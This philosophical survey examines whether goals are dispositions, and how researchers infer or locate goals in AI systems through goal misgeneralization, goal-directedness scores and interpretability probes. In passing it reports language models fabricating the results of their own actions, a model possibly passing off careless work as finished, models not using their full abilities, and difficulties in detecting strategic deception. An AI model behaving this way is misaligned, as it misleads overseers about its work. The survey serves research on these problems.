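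Schwitzgebel has replied by imagining a planet with only one small patch of water, which the inhabitants keep pure with devices that instantly enclose anything that falls in. Sugar never dissolves there, but it is still soluble, because being soluble means dissolving when nothing interferes. Similarly, the spartans still have a tendency to scream, but their determination to hide their pain interferes with it. Schwitzgebel holds a dispositional theory of belief and other attitudes, though not of pain. His reply works well for intentions. A man who intends to resign on Friday may make sure nobody suspects it, but he still rehearses what he will say, and he would be dismayed to learn that his manager is away that day.

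One worry is that "when nothing interferes" could excuse any failure. Schwitzgebel accepts that what we treat as normal depends partly on what we find useful to ignore. But in Putnam's story, at least, we can say what interferes.

Galen Strawson's *Mental Reality* (1994) describes the Weather Watchers, intelligent creatures rooted to the ground who take a profound interest in the local weather. They have sensations, beliefs and desires, but they aren't holding back any behaviour, because their bodies are incapable of it. One of them may long for rain all morning and be delighted when it comes, without being disposed to do anything about it. Strawson used them to argue against the idea that wanting something is being disposed to act so as to get it. Roughley, in *Wanting and Affect*, thinks the story succeeds against this idea, but that Strawson gives little argument for his own account, which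 ties wanting closely to pleasure.

Human beings may have such desires too. Milligan (2007), in *Whimsical Desires*, mentions wanting the sun to shine on some remote future date. Since this may seem too idle to be a real desire, he adds a better case. Suppose your closest friend has worked for years on a theory that the strange stuff on a distant planet is water. You want him to be right, so once you understand his theory, you want the stuff to be water, perhaps badly, for his sake. But you aren't disposed to do anything about what the stuff is made of.

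One might object that you would do something if you thought it would help. Milligan answers that this shows only that you are disposed to acquire a disposition. Otherwise, he thinks, we could say that Gandhi was disposed to commit mass murder, because he would have tried to if he had come to think it desirable. So when Milligan asks what someone is disposed to do, he holds fixed her beliefs about what is desirable and which actions would bring it about. He acknowledges that some philosophers, such as Michael Smith, regard the distinction between having a disposition and being disposed to acquire one as a quibble.

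Milligan is right about Gandhi, but he goes too far in ruling out new beliefs about means. While the woman waits for her bus, she doesn't yet believe she needs a taxi to catch the 8:10. By Milligan's standard, she isn't disposed to hail one until she changes her mind about how to get to the station. Yet her readiness to find another way if the bus fails is one of the clearest differences between her and someone who merely wants to catch the train. A dispositionalist could accept Milligan's terminology and say that an intention consists partly of dispositions to acquire dispositions.

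In any case, these examples concern desire. People can want it to rain, but they can only intend to do things. A Weather Watcher could perhaps intend to count the clouds before noon, since she can count in her head, but then she would be disposed to count them. A creature that never acts outwardly can have many desires but hardly any goals, even in the broad sense. Carruthers similarly complains in *Pleasure and Desire* that many philosophers confuse desires that involve feeling with goal states, which he considers quite distinct.

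The Weather Watchers are a counterexample to theories that mention only dispositions to act. They don't refute Schwitzgebel's account, even when it is applied to desire, because a Weather Watcher who longs for rain is disposed to picture it and to feel cheated if the clouds pass over.

### A hundred abilities or twenty

None of these cases gives reason to expect a separate inner item for each goal. At most, Block and Peacocke have shown that an agent needs the right internal organisation. Gareth Evans made this idea more precise in a discussion of language.

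We can understand sentences we have never heard before. Philosophers explain this with theories that give a meaning to each word and rules for combining words. Hardly anyone can state such a theory for their own language, so these philosophers say speakers know it tacitly. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge of Language*, this kind of knowledge is largely or entirely inaccessible to consciousness. But two different theories can match in the meaning they give each sentence, and then it is hard to see what could make a speaker tacitly know one rather than the other.

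Evans (1981), in *Semantic Theory and Tacit Knowledge*, considered a language with ten names and ten predicates, which make 100 sentences. The name *a* stands for John and the predicate *F* means "is bald", so *Fa* means that John is bald. Similarly, *Gb* means that Harry is happy. One theory of this language lists the 100 sentences with their meanings. Another has an entry for each of the twenty words and a rule for combining them.

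Evans proposed that someone who tacitly knows the theory with twenty entries has a disposition corresponding to each word. Roughly, to know tacitly that *a* stands for John is to be disposed, on hearing *a* with any predicate one knows, to judge that the sentence is true if and only if John is as the predicate describes. Evans meant that a single underlying state explains why the speaker gets all ten sentences about John right. Wright (1986) explains in *Theory of Meaning a Philosophical Project?* that, on this view, a theory of meaning has to fit the causal structure of the physical states, presumably in the brain, that constitute the speaker's dispositions.

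Suppose one speaker has 100 separate abilities and another has about twenty that combine. They behave alike until they learn something, suffer damage or have to correct a mistake.

| What happens | 100 separate abilities | About 20 abilities that combine |
|---|---|---|
| The speaker has learned every sentence except *Ga* | has to learn *Ga* separately | understands *Ga* on first hearing it |
| The language gains a new name | has ten sentences to learn | has one word to learn |
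| An injury destroys one ability | loses one sentence | loses all ten sentences containing a certain word |
| Someone points out that in *Fa* the name stands for John's brother | corrects *Fa* | corrects all ten sentences containing *a* |

Martin Davies developed the idea during the 1980s. He required the causal structure in the speaker to mirror the structure of derivations in the theory. Wherever the theory uses one entry to derive the meanings of several sentences, a single state of the speaker must help explain how she understands all of them. Davies also required that revising this state would revise her understanding of all those sentences together. This addition is sensible because it excludes background conditions such as the supply of oxygen to her brain, which helps explain all her judgements about John but is not what changes when she corrects a mistake about his name.

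Some of these tests would not expose Block's machine. Its list covers whole conversations, including those in which the judge introduces a new name or corrects a mistake, and the programmers would have written suitable replies for the rest of the hour. Damaging the list would expose the machine. Deleting one line could cause errors only in a conversation that followed that line, so no single deletion could cause mistakes about John in every conversation that mentions him.

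### One cause for many actions

We can likewise ask whether one underlying cause explains many actions that serve the same goal. The woman set her alarm, turned down breakfast and hailed a taxi. Her goal of catching the 8:10 may explain all three. Or she may always get up at 6:30, dislike eating with other people and take a taxi whenever a bus is late. To find out, we could tell her the evening before that her meeting has moved online. If one cause lies behind all three actions, she will reset her alarm, tell her friend she can come to breakfast after all, and stay away from the bus stop. If she has three unrelated habits, the news won't change them.

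Passing this test doesn't require one inner item for each goal. A hospital robot that can take any of ten supplies to any of ten wards has 100 possible errands. Its builder could install a separate routine for each errand, or install ten routines for fetching supplies and ten for finding wards, and have the robot run them in pairs. In the paired design, no part belongs only to the errand of taking blood to ward 4, because the robot also uses the blood routine for the nine other wards and the ward 4 routine for the nine other supplies. But this design is far better organised than a list of 100 separate routines, because if ward 4 moves to another floor, the builder can correct ten errands by changing one routine.

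The common cause doesn't have to be in one place either. Each goal of the agent with two weights was spread over both weights, but the agent could still lose one goal and keep the other. So Ramsey, Stich and Garon's finding that information is spread across a network doesn't by itself show that the network would fail Evans's test.

Fodor could say that the paired robot represents its errand with a two-word sentence. Davies came close to agreeing in "Aunty's Own Argument for the Language of Thought" (1992). He argued that if one mechanism is to deal with all a person's thoughts about John, those thoughts must share some physical feature for it to respond to, much as the ten sentences about John share the letter *a*. Davies counted such features as a kind of syntax, which he took to be enough for a language of thought. His argument depends on the premise that thinking requires such common mechanisms,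 which a dispositionalist may not accept. Even if he is right, his argument, like Fodor's argument from systematicity, doesn't require a separate stored sentence for each intention.

A system doesn't have a goal just because one cause produces several useful responses in it. When someone is frightened, adrenaline speeds up her heart, widens her airways and releases sugar into her blood. These changes would all help her to run away, but they happen whether or not running would do any good, as when she is frightened in a dentist's chair.

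Evans argued that tacit knowledge falls short of belief because it lacks belief's flexibility. A rat that became ill after eating a certain food will avoid that food, but the state that produces this avoidance may do nothing else. A man who believes that a food is poisonous can avoid it, feed it to an enemy or eat it in order to die, depending on what he wants. A goal needs similar flexibility. A woman set on catching the 8:10 train may go to the bus stop, to a taxi or to her neighbour's door, depending on what she believes will get her to the station.

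It is harder to settle whether a goal needs a common cause, but people's reactions to the digger wasp suggest that they expect one. A wasp brings a paralysed cricket to her burrow, leaves it at the entrance, goes in to inspect, and comes out to drag the cricket inside. The naturalist Jean-Henri Fabre moved the cricket a short distance while the wasp was in the burrow. She brought it back to the entrance and went in to inspect again. He reported that she did this forty times, though other wasps he tested were harder to fool. On hearing this, many people stop saying that the wasp is trying to feed her young, and say instead that she has a series of routines that usually end with her young being fed. They change their minds because actions that seemed to serve one aim turn out to have separate triggers. The woman's friends would have no such reason to change their minds if they learned that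 she lacked the brain state imagined earlier, provided that her alarm, her breakfast and her taxi all still depended on whether she was going.

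## Can an AI system's goals be inferred from its behaviour alone?

The woman's friends could find out whether she was set on catching the 8:10 by telling her that her meeting had moved online and watching what she did differently. AI researchers have turned tests like this into mathematical definitions that anyone can apply to a program without looking inside it for a stored goal. Three of these definitions come from overlapping groups of researchers, all of which included Tom Everitt of Google DeepMind.

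### If its actions had different effects

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would change its policy, or rule for what to do in each situation, if its actions affected the world differently. A rock might be exactly the right size to block a pipe, but it is not an agent, because it wouldn't grow if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit is an agent, because it would choose a different price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

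Their main example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. It can set off left or right, but the floor is icy, and a quarter of the time it slides the opposite way. The cheese is on the right nine times out of ten. If the mouse sets off right, its chance of getting the cheese is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and if it sets off left, 0.3. If the ice gets so bad that the mouse slides the wrong way three-quarters of the time, the two chances swap. Given enough trials to learn this, a mouse that is after the cheese will start setting off left, away from where the cheese usually is, while a mouse that sets off right out of habit will keep doing so.

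A thermostat fails the test because it would still switch the heater on in a cold room even if someone had rewired the heater to cool the room. Its designers would have built it differently had they known about the rewiring, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with its design process as an agent. They say something similar about reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. The program usually stops learning when training ends, so it can't adapt if its actions start to have different effects. They therefore generally count the training process as an agent, but not the trained program. Similarly, the goal of the chess program that looks up its endgame moves in a table might belong to the people who made the table.

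The verdict on trained programs depends on which changes we consider. A frozen policy won't adapt to a change it can't detect, but neither would the woman if nobody had told her about her meeting. Kenton and colleagues allow that people need to be suitably informed to adapt. A language model's weights are frozen too, but it may act differently if a user tells it in a message that an action now has a different effect.

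### What the action was for

In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) try to identify which of an action's effects the agent intended. Roughly, an agent intends to cause an outcome if, had that outcome been guaranteed anyway, some other action would have been just as good for the agent. In one of their examples, Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. He would have no reason to start the fire if he were certain to get the money anyway, but he would still start it if the car were certain to be destroyed anyway. So he intended to get the money but not to destroy the car.

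People often act for several reasons, none sufficient on its own. Suppose Alice gives to charity because she wants to help, to look good to her friends and to get a tax deduction. Each benefit is worth 4 to her and the donation costs 5, so giving is worth 12 − 5 = 7. If one benefit were guaranteed whether or not she gave, keeping her money would be worth only 4, so she would still give. If two were guaranteed, keeping it would be worth 8, so she wouldn't. Ward and colleagues look for the smallest sets of outcomes that, if guaranteed, would remove the agent's reason to act, and they count everything in such a set as intended. Any two of Alice's benefits form such a set, so she intends all three, but she doesn't intend to receive the charity's newsletter, which is in none of the sets.

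Ward and colleagues' definition conflicts with Davidson's view that a person can have two sufficient reasons for an action and act on only one. When the woman hailed a taxi in the rain, catching the train and keeping her coat dry were each reason enough. If only one of them were guaranteed, she would still have the other as a reason to hail the taxi, so the smallest set contains both, and by this definition she intended both. Under the definition, she could not have acted on just one of these reasons unless her preferences were different.

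The definition has two versions. One depends on what the agent believes and prefers. Suppose Louis, on his way to murder his uncle, is so nervous that he loses control of his car and kills a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. Louis did not intend this death, because as far as he knew the pedestrian was someone else. The other version uses only behaviour, testing whether the agent changes its policy when the outcome is fixed. Ward and colleagues prove that the two versions agree under two conditions, which few real agents come close to meeting: the agent would do the best thing available under every possible change, and it would change its policy only when it strictly gained.

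Ward and colleagues tried the behavioural version on GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023. When a user said he might be having a heart attack and asked whether to chew aspirin, GPT-4 told him to call for emergency help and not to treat himself. When he added that an ambulance was on its way, it told him to chew the aspirin. Ward and colleagues take this as evidence that GPT-4 had intended him to get help. In another test, they instructed GPT-4 to make the user say "banana". It gave hints about a yellow fruit and stopped when the user mentioned a banana, but kept hinting when he mentioned an apple instead.

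The method gave an awkward result when a user asked GPT-4 to translate French instructions for making the explosive C-4. GPT-4 translated them, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make C-4. Applied naively, the definition implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach him to make explosives. Ward and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the user named the explosive. Or it may have recognised this all along, and the mention of C-4 may have led it to put being harmless ahead of being helpful.

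Another difficulty is that adding a sentence to guarantee an outcome also changes the words the model responds to. In the banana game, the apple controlled for this by changing the words without bringing about the outcome. A similar control here would mention C-4 without implying that the user knew how to make it. If GPT-4 also refused in that case, its refusal would not be evidence that it had meant to teach the user.

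### Better than tossing a coin

These tests give yes-or-no answers. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, ask instead how strongly a system's behaviour points to a goal. They build on Dennett's intentional stance by measuring how much attributing a goal helps us to predict behaviour:

1. Choose a possible goal, and give each outcome a number for how well it serves that goal.
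2. For each level of success that a system could reach, write down the most random policy that reaches it. These policies are the goal's predictions, with as few other assumptions as possible.
3. Find the one that best predicts what the system actually does.
4. Subtract the accuracy of a prediction that treats all the options as equally likely.

For a single choice among *n* options, the score is

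*G* = max<sub>*q*</sub> E[ln *q*(*a*)] − ln(1/*n*)

Here *a* is the option the system takes, *q*(*a*) is the probability that a policy from step 2 gives that option, and E is the average over what the system does. For a longer task, the score is the sum of these terms over every choice.

Suppose a system has two options and 90% of the time takes the one that serves the goal. A policy that predicts this option with probability *q* has an average accuracy of 0.9 ln *q* + 0.1 ln(1 − *q*). This is highest when *q* is 0.9, where it equals −0.095 − 0.230 = −0.325. Treating the options as equally likely gives ln(1/2) = −0.693. The score is the difference, −0.325 + 0.693, or about 0.37 nats (a nat is like a bit but uses natural logarithms). It can also be written as ln 2 − *H*(0.9, 0.1), where *H*(0.9, 0.1) = 0.325 is the entropy, a measure of how unpredictable the choice remains.

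If nine of ten such choices serve the goal, the policy that gives each goal-serving choice a 90% probability makes that sequence about 40 times as probable as coin-tossing does, a difference of 0.37 nats per choice.

| How often the system takes the option that serves the goal | Score in nats |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
| 80% | 0.19 |
| 90% | 0.37 |
| 100% | 0.69 |
| 10% | 0.37 |

The last row looks odd, because a mouse that avoids cheese nine times out of ten gets the same score as one that goes to it nine times out of ten. MacDermott and colleagues are measuring how unlikely it is that the result was an accident. They mention that one could make the score negative for any system that does worse than chance.

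A system that scores high for one goal can also score high for others. MacDermott and colleagues tested this on a grid where the agent had to reach a target while avoiding a cliff. As they enlarged the target from one square to four, the best policy's score for reaching it went down, since more policies would have succeeded. But the agent always headed for the nearest target squares, so it kept a high score for the narrower goal of reaching those squares. They also prove that when a system can affect an outcome only through an earlier state, it scores at least as high for the earlier state as for the outcome. If the woman's movements can get her onto the train only by getting her onto the platform, she will score at least as high for being on the platform as for being on the train.

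The result also depends on which variables the researcher chooses. Anything that always does the same thing in the same circumstances gets the maximum score for the "goal" of doing exactly what it does. MacDermott and colleagues therefore say that scoring a language model against the text it produces wouldn't be very informative.

### The coin at the end of the level

In the video game CoinRun, the player starts at the left of a level and has to dodge monsters and other obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on levels in which the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. The agents received a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and 0 for everything else, and they became good at getting to the end of the level. The researchers then put the coin in random places that the agent could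 reach. In a typical failure, the agent missed the coin and carried on to the end.

During training, "get the coin" and "get to the right-hand end" had required the same moves, so no amount of watching could have told them apart. *CoinRun* (2023), a follow-up, trained its agents on 100,000 levels for 200 million time steps. In that study, the agent with standard training did 3.63% better than its baseline when the coin had moved. The follow-up suggests that the agent may plausibly have done better because it had learned to avoid monsters, lava and getting stuck, so the result need not mean that it had any interest in the coin.

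The goal the agent learned depended on the range of training examples. The more often Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in training, the less often the agent ignored it. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Shah, Varma and colleagues trained an agent with coins scattered over only the rightmost 20% of the level, and it learned to pursue coins anywhere in the level.

Ward and colleagues apply their definition to both agents. The agent with standard training keeps going to the end even when the coin is right in front of it, so it did not intend to get the coin. The agent with varied training changes course to get the coin, so it did. This seems right, and the experimenters did not have to look inside either network to find it out. They needed a situation in which the two goals required different moves. Moving the coin still left questions open, such as whether the first agent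 was trying to reach the wall or just tended to run right, but further levels could settle those too.

In practice, researchers can test for a rival goal only if they have thought of it. MacDermott and colleagues note that their score covers only the conditions in which someone has observed the system. Two goals that fit its behaviour equally well in those conditions may lead to very different predictions in others.

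### The same behaviour and the opposite goal

Running every such experiment would still not rule out all the rival attributions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, imagine an observer who already knows an agent's entire policy π, meaning what it would do in every situation. The observer wants to split this policy into a reward function *R* and a planner *p*. The reward function specifies how good each action is for the agent in each situation. The planner turns a reward function into a policy, and contains all the agent's skill, biases and mistakes. A pair fits the behaviour if *p*(*R*) = π.

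They prove that for any policy and any reward function, there is a planner that makes the two fit. The proof is trivial, since one can choose a planner that produces that policy whatever the reward. Here are four ways to describe a mouse that always goes to the cheese:

| What the mouse wants | How it chooses |
|---|---|
| The cheese | It picks the move that serves its goal best |
| To avoid the cheese | It picks the move that serves its goal worst |
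| Nothing | It follows a fixed routine |
| To make exactly the moves it makes | It picks the move it likes best at that moment |

Armstrong and Mindermann find that choosing the simplest description doesn't help, where simplicity is measured by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the description. A program can get from the first row to the second by reversing two signs. The last two rows need little more than the policy itself, which any adequate description has to reproduce. A realistic description of a human is probably longer, because it would have to specify details such as how much an irrelevant number changes what someone will pay for chocolate, and why the effect seems weaker for wine. The claim that a realistic description is longer is a conjecture, and the whole argument assumes a reasonable programming language, though nobody has managed to define what counts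 as reasonable.

Yet people agree fairly well about what other people want. When the woman walks to platform 2 and misses her train, everyone there can see that she made a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour, and that nobody could have learned these assumptions from observation alone.

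This is a serious problem for the view that having a goal is just being disposed to behave in certain ways, because the observer in the proof knows all those dispositions. Schwitzgebel can add dispositions to think and feel. Dennett can add that the right interpretation is the one on which the agent is rational, but the mouse is perfectly rational on the interpretation in the fourth row, and someone who fell downstairs would be too on an interpretation of the same kind. So he also needs to rule out goals that merely list the agent's own moves, as MacDermott and colleagues in effect do by scoring systems on outcomes instead of actions.

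The second row is harder to rule out, and it is also why avoiding the cheese scores as high as pursuing it. Looking inside the system may not settle the matter, because we decide what a stored number means by looking at what the program does with it. A chess program could store a penalty for each position and pick the move with the lowest penalty, and nobody would say that it wanted high penalties and was bad at getting them. In a case this simple, the first two rows seem to describe the same fact in different notation.

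An agent's goals are hard to infer from its behaviour alone when it is neither perfectly good nor perfectly bad at getting what it wants. A smoker who has failed to quit five times may want to stop but lack the willpower, or may want to smoke and enjoy making resolutions. Someone trying to help her needs to know which. Everything she does might fit either explanation, so we would choose between them partly on the basis of our beliefs about people in general.

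### Half-hearted, or after something else?

Language models raise this problem in a new form. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, a system that lacks the skill to get what it is after will score low. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, wanted to separate trying from succeeding, so they defined goal-directedness as the tendency to use one's resources and abilities to achieve a given goal:

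goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of abilities − random result)

The model had to stack imaginary blocks. Each block was between 5 and 10 cm high, and the model could measure it as often as it liked, with a random error each time that had a standard deviation of 10% of the height. In one task, it had to find the two tallest blocks and build a tower from them. The researchers separately tested how accurately the model could estimate the height of a single block, then simulated how tall its towers would be if it measured every block as carefully as it did in that test. If random towers averaged 15 cm, the simulated towers 18 cm and the model's actual towers 17 cm, the model would score (17 − 15)/(18 − 15), or about 0.67.

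Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, running each task and subtask 30 times with three, four and five blocks. Most models did not fully use their abilities. Every model took significantly fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably measure them several times, and built a poor tower anyway. Telling a model to "really go for it" improved its results but left them well below what it could do. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four main tasks, which suggests that the score reflects something fairly stable about each model.

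All these models are now old, and the researchers had to leave out systems that reason at length before answering, because those kept making up the results of their own actions. So we shouldn't assume that today's models would behave the same way. The method also has a weakness, which Everitt and colleagues acknowledge. It measures effort only towards the goal in the prompt, but developers may have trained the models to keep their answers short and finish promptly. A model that measures each block once may be making little effort to build a good tower, or full effort to build a fairly good one quickly. Both pairs of goal and planner fit the same behaviour, as Armstrong and Mindermann would predict.

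*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) also starts from the problem that an agent may have a goal but repeatedly fail to achieve it because it lacks the ability. It tests the agent's capability and checks whether its behaviour stays the same when a grid is changed in ways that leave the task equally difficult. It then adds evidence from probes of the network's internal activity.

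### Do these scores measure anything in the system?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. In their view, a goal-directedness score measures only how well a formal model fits a system.

Some of their objections to MacDermott and colleagues are weak. They imagine a mouse in a grid with no cheese, where all behaviour is equally good at getting cheese, and object that every mouse is then equally directed at cheese. But all these mice score 0, as they surely should. Their mouse that ends up in a black hole whichever way it turns also scores 0, because when every move leads to the same result, the goal predicts the mouse's behaviour no better than chance. A mouse with no cheese in reach might still want some, just as the Weather Watchers want rain, but MacDermott and colleagues claim only to measure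 evidence of a goal, and say that a mouse can have a goal without showing evidence of it.

Rajcic and Søgaard are more convincing about how finely to describe a goal. Does the mouse want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry? Would it accept cream cheese, or cheese that it could eat only tomorrow? An experiment could answer any one of these questions, but there is no end to them, so a researcher has to decide which ones matter before calculating anything. Still, we have the same difficulty with people. The woman may never have considered whether she would accept a replacement bus that left at 8:10, and there may be no fact about whether her intention covers it. That makes her intention vague at the edges, but it doesn't make it a matter of opinion whether she was trying to get to the station.

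They also point out that MacDermott and colleagues' method suits an agent acting alone. When two mice compete for one piece of cheese, the best move for each depends on what the other will do, and a mouse that heads away from the cheese may be bluffing or may have a poor sense of smell. Calculations that allow for this soon become unmanageable. But a quantity can be objective even if nobody can calculate it. For example, perfect play from the opening position in chess either leads to a draw or doesn't, even though nobody knows which.

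Rajcic and Søgaard warn that both behavioural measures and attempts to find goals inside networks risk reifying goals, and they prefer to watch agents interact in realistic simulations. Their warning applies to the Functional Intentionality Test, a recent proposal that Chiappetta and Mahari based on American case law and philosophical writing about intent. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of ways to assess AI agents, describes the test. It grades a system on purpose, foresight, volition, commitment over time and coherence, and the grades are meant to serve as thresholds for managing risk. For purpose, it checks whether the system keeps to a goal when instructions are ambiguous and when someone tries to divert it. A system at level 1 can restate its goal but is easily redirected, and one at level 2 keeps its goal within a single context. These criteria are all behavioural, but the survey's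 description of level 0 begins with "No goal representation", which is a claim about what is inside the system. A system could fail all of these checks and still represent a goal internally that it was too easily distracted to pursue.

Uncertainty about goals matters to people who want to catch AI systems deceiving their users. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, discuss methods for predicting when a system is being strategically deceptive, possibly without any evidence from its behaviour. To test such a detector, researchers need examples that they can confidently label as deceptive or honest. Smith and colleagues argue that researchers currently lack such examples, and that the proposed workarounds seem useful but insufficient on their own. If a model measures each block once and then reports that its two towers are the same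 height when they aren't, for example, it may have made an honest mistake, or it may be passing off careless work as finished. To label the example, someone has to decide what the model was trying to do, so even a detector that reads a network's internal activity depends on a judgement about goals that someone made without the detector.

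## Have researchers found goals represented inside neural networks?

Researchers have found patterns of activity inside neural networks that represent where a target is, which task to perform or which word should end a line of verse. Changing these patterns changed what the networks did. But the best-known experiments don't show a network keeping to a goal the way the woman keeps to her plan to catch the 8:10. In some of them, it also isn't clear whether the researchers changed a goal or something more like a belief.

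### Reading information and showing that a network uses it

A probe is a simple model that researchers train to read a piece of information from a network's internal activity. To look for a representation of cats, for example, they record the activity while the network processes pictures of cats and of other things, then train the probe to tell the two sets of recordings apart. Critics object that correlations like the one between this activity and cats are easy to find, as Chalmers (2025) explains in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*. The network may not use the information that the probe reads.

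To find out whether a network uses some information, researchers intervene, meaning they change its activity and watch what it does. One of Chalmers's examples is a network that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained to play the board game Othello. Their probes could read from the network's activity whether a given square held a black tile. When they changed the activity for a black tile on square e4 into the activity for a white one, the network made moves that suited a board with a white tile there.

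*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four standards for deciding whether something inside a language model is enough like a belief to count as one. All four are matters of degree. The paper covers only beliefs, but its standards can be adapted to goals.

| Standard | For a belief | For a goal |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Where the model ought to know the answer, the beliefs that researchers read from it are mostly true | The goal that researchers read from the system predicts what it does, even where rival goals require different moves |
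| Coherence | The beliefs fit together and survive rewording | The goal survives rewording, and the system's plans fit together |
| Uniformity | The model marks truth in the same way in every subject | The system marks its goals in the same way, whatever they are about |
| Use | The model relies on the belief in working out what to write | When researchers change the representation, the system pursues something else by suitable means |

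High accuracy doesn't show that a probe detects what it was trained to detect. Herrmann and Levinstein retested probes that had used a model's activity to tell true statements from false ones with over 80% accuracy. Those statements were all simple, such as "Paris is the capital of France". When they added negated statements, such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on a set of common facts fell to between 40% and 60%, even when the probes had been trained on other negated sentences. The probes had learned to detect something other than truth. On any list of settled facts, many other properties accompany truth, such as being easy to check online. Probes for goals can have the same problem. A probe trained on the original CoinRun levels, for example, might pick up either the goal of reaching the coin or the goal of reaching the right-hand end.

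Goals are also harder to probe for than beliefs. Researchers train a probe for belief on statements they already know to be true or false. To train one for goals, they would need examples of systems whose goals they already knew, and Chalmers doubts that probing extends to goals without such independent information. Researchers could try to supply it by telling a system what to aim for, but the probe might then learn only to detect the instruction, which a system can register without adopting it as a goal.

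The standard of coherence fits intentions better than it fits desires. Desires can reasonably conflict, so it would be a mistake to reject a representation of one desire because it clashes with another.

Interventions can also have patchy results. Chalmers describes how Meng and colleagues edited a language model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The edited model then advised people who wanted to see the tower to fly to Rome, so the edit had done more than swap one word for another. But when researchers prompted a model edited this way with "Rome has a tower called", it didn't continue with "the Eiffel Tower". Editing a goal might likewise affect only some of the actions that serve it.

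Even when an intervention works, researchers still have to ask what they have changed. On the AITEC Philosophy Podcast, the philosopher Iwan Williams distinguishes beliefs from intentions with the example of beer in a fridge. If there is no beer in the fridge, a man who believes there is should change his belief, while a man who intends to put some there should change what is in the fridge. Both states are about beer in the fridge, so a probe that detected only this content could not distinguish them. As Chalmers points out, it matters a great deal whether an AI system believes that there has been an earthquake or has an earthquake as its goal.

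### The mouse and the cheese

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, looked for goals inside a network that steers a mouse through mazes. The network came from the researchers who had moved the coin in CoinRun. During training, the cheese was always somewhere in the five-by-five block of squares at the top right of the maze. When Mini and colleagues put it elsewhere, the mouse sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the top right corner.

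They collected about 5,000 mazes in which the mouse reaches a junction where it has to choose between the cheese and the corner. They could predict its choice 82.4% of the time from three distances, such as the distance from the junction to the cheese. Always guessing "cheese" would have been right 71.4% of the time. The mouse was more likely to choose cheese that was close in a straight line, even when they allowed for walking distance. They concluded that the network pursues two goals and that its surroundings affect which one it pursues.

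About halfway through the network, its activity forms 128 16-by-16 grids of numbers, and each position on a grid corresponds to a position in the maze. The researchers picked out by eye eleven grids in which the high numbers appeared where the cheese was, then replaced them with grids recorded in other mazes. The mouse's most likely move at the junction changed in 40% of cases when the cheese had been in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it had been in the same place. The eleven grids therefore affect the mouse mainly by marking where the cheese is, though they seem to affect it slightly in other ways too.

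The researchers also raised a single number, out of 32,768, in one of the eleven grids. The mouse often ignored the real cheese and headed for the part of the maze that corresponded to that number. The edit didn't always work, just as the mouse didn't always go to the real cheese. The further a square was from the route to the top right-hand corner, the harder it was to send the mouse there.

To measure how well this worked, they removed the cheese, aimed an edit at each square in turn, and took the geometric mean of the probabilities of the moves leading straight to that square. In 13-by-13 mazes, this mean averaged 0.647 when they edited one grid and 0.695 when they edited all eleven. These are probabilities per move, so the chance of taking the whole direct route is lower. With a mean of 0.647, it is about 1% for a ten-move route (0.647¹⁰), although a mouse that takes a detour may still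 reach the square.

Mini and colleagues call these grids goal representations. The grids do represent where a target is, but they may be closer to beliefs than to goals. If someone tells the woman that the 8:10 now leaves from platform 5, she will walk there, but her goal will be the same. Editing a grid seems to affect the mouse similarly, since the mouse goes to a new place as though the cheese were there. A clearer change of goal would be for the mouse to run away from the cheese while its record of the cheese's position stayed the same.

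Perhaps a network this simple has no separate beliefs and goals. A belief can serve many different aims, but as far as anyone knows, the mouse uses the cheese's position only to go there, and it doesn't always succeed. As with Evans's rat, which only avoids the food that made it ill, the state that represents the cheese's position may be the same state that sends the mouse there.

The experiment also bears on whether a goal has to be a discrete item. The network spreads the cheese's position over eleven grids, and it must also track the cheese in ways the researchers didn't find, because moving the actual cheese redirected the mouse more reliably than any edit did. Yet the researchers could shift the pull of the cheese while the pull of the corner remained. This suggests that the two pulls are at least partly separate in function, which is the kind of separateness that mattered to Ramsey,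 Stich and Garon. Mini and colleagues identified a mechanism only for the cheese, so the pull of the corner might come from another represented target or just from a tendency to go up and to the right.

### Planning a few moves ahead

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) examines an agent that learned the puzzle game Sokoban by trial and error. In Sokoban, the player must push every box onto a target square. The player can't pull, so a box pushed into a corner stays there, and a careless early move can make the puzzle impossible to solve. The agent's designers had not given it an explicit model of how its moves would change the board, yet it behaved as if it were planning.

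The researchers first worked out which concepts would help an agent plan in the game Sokoban. They then used probes to look for these concepts in the agent's activity, and found that it formed plans to push particular boxes to particular targets. They could also steer the agent by altering these plans inside the network. According to the study, this was the first evidence from inside such an agent, and not just from its behaviour, that it can learn to plan.

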